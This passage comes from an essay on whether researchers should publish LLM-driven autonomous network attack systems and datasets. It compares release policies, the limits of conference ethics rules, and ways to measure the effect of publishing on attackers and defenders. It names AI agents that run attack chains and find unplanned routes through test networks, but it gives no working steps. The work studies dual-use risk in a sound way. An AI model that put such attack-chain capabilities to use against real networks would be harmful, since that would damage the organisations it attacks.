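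The developers also argued that dual-use security tools have often helped defenders more than attackers. One of their examples is fuzzing, which finds bugs by feeding a program large amounts of unusual input. This comparison fits attack chains poorly. When a defender finds a bug by fuzzing, the program's maintainers can fix it for everyone. But an attack chain built from known weaknesses and ordinary administrative tools often has no single bug to fix, so each organisation has to improve its own defences.

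*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025), which introduced the specialised system Cochise, cites a consensus among security researchers that openness makes everyone safer. The paper released its prototype and all of its logs. Open tools have helped defenders, and AURORA could not exist without them. But that consensus formed when attackers needed considerable skill to use the tools, so it is worth reconsidering now that an AI agent can operate them.

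### Comparing release policies

Researchers have more options than publishing everything or nothing.

| Policy | What defenders get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Full release, with notice to model companies | Attacks they can run and study | Nobody can withdraw it, and the notice doesn't restrict open-weight models |
| Results only | A measure of what models can do | Outsiders can't check the test or reuse it |
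| Access for vetted researchers | Working attacks, if they qualify | Somebody has to judge applicants, and copies can leak |
| Delayed release | Working attacks, after a wait | The wait helps only if somebody uses it to improve defences |
| Recordings only | Data for testing and training detectors | They can't test whether a product would block the attack |

Publishing only results suits tests of dangerous capabilities. NIST reports how far Kimi K3 got through The Last Ones, which lets readers compare it with other models without showing them how to attack the network. But readers have to trust the testers, and they learn about mistakes like the setup error in Zero Energy only if the testers find and disclose them.

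Vetted access would suit AURORA's attack chains reasonably well, because their main users are security companies and university groups that can prove their identity. OpenAI already restricts its more permissive cyber models to approved users. But vetting would slow research and could exclude students and small organisations, so it makes sense only where a release would give attackers more than current AI agents already do. The case for vetting is fairly weak for chains made from well-known tools, but it would be much stronger for a dataset of the unplanned routes that GPT-6.2 Astra found through Zero Energy.

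Delaying publication works best when a particular company has something to fix. Security researchers commonly give a software developer time to repair a new flaw before describing it publicly. AURORA's attack chains use no new flaws, so a delay would have achieved little unless security companies had used it to improve their detection. GridStratLLM is a better candidate for delay because two monitoring products missed most of the attackers' connections, and the products' developers could have worked on the problem before the attack software became public.

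Carefully labeled recordings of attacks are a sensible default because they give researchers much of the benefit at the lowest risk, at least for comparing detectors. A researcher who also wants to publish working attacks should explain what defenders can do with them that they couldn't do with recordings. There is a decent case for publishing AURORA's attack chains, since a company can run them against its own products.

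### Conference rules and the missing measurements

Conferences can influence these choices because researchers want to publish there. *Recognition Without Mitigation* lists six major security conferences that had ethics requirements as of 2026 and reserved the right to reject papers that didn't comply: USENIX Security, IEEE S&P, IEEE EuroS&P, ACM CCS, NDSS and ACM AsiaCCS.

The same paper audits the ethics of 54 autonomous attack systems, published between 2023 and 2026, against 11 criteria drawn from those conferences' rules and from the Menlo Report, a set of ethical principles for computing research. The aim is to find out whether researchers also act to contain the danger or only acknowledge it, which the title implies is easier.

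Conference rules have limited effect because researchers often put a paper and its code online long before a conference accepts it. The first version of the AURORA paper appeared in July 2024, about two years before the conference that accepted it. A rejection would not have removed any copies already downloaded. Rules would have more effect if universities or funders applied them before the first upload.

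The audit covers what researchers write about ethics, not the effects of what they release. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured whether publishing attack datasets helps attackers or defenders more. The developers of Incalmo and AURORA had to rely on judgement, as do their critics.

Researchers could measure each side separately. To estimate the help to attackers, they could repeat RAND's randomised trial, giving every participant an AI agent but only half of them the dataset. Comparing people who have the dataset with people who have nothing would exaggerate its effect, because real attackers can already use agents.

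Defenders could tune one copy of a detector with the published attacks and another without them, then test both on intrusions from after the dataset's release. Incident responders could check whether the published attack chains turn up in real break-ins. A match would be clear evidence of misuse, but failing to find one would prove little because an attacker can easily change a script.
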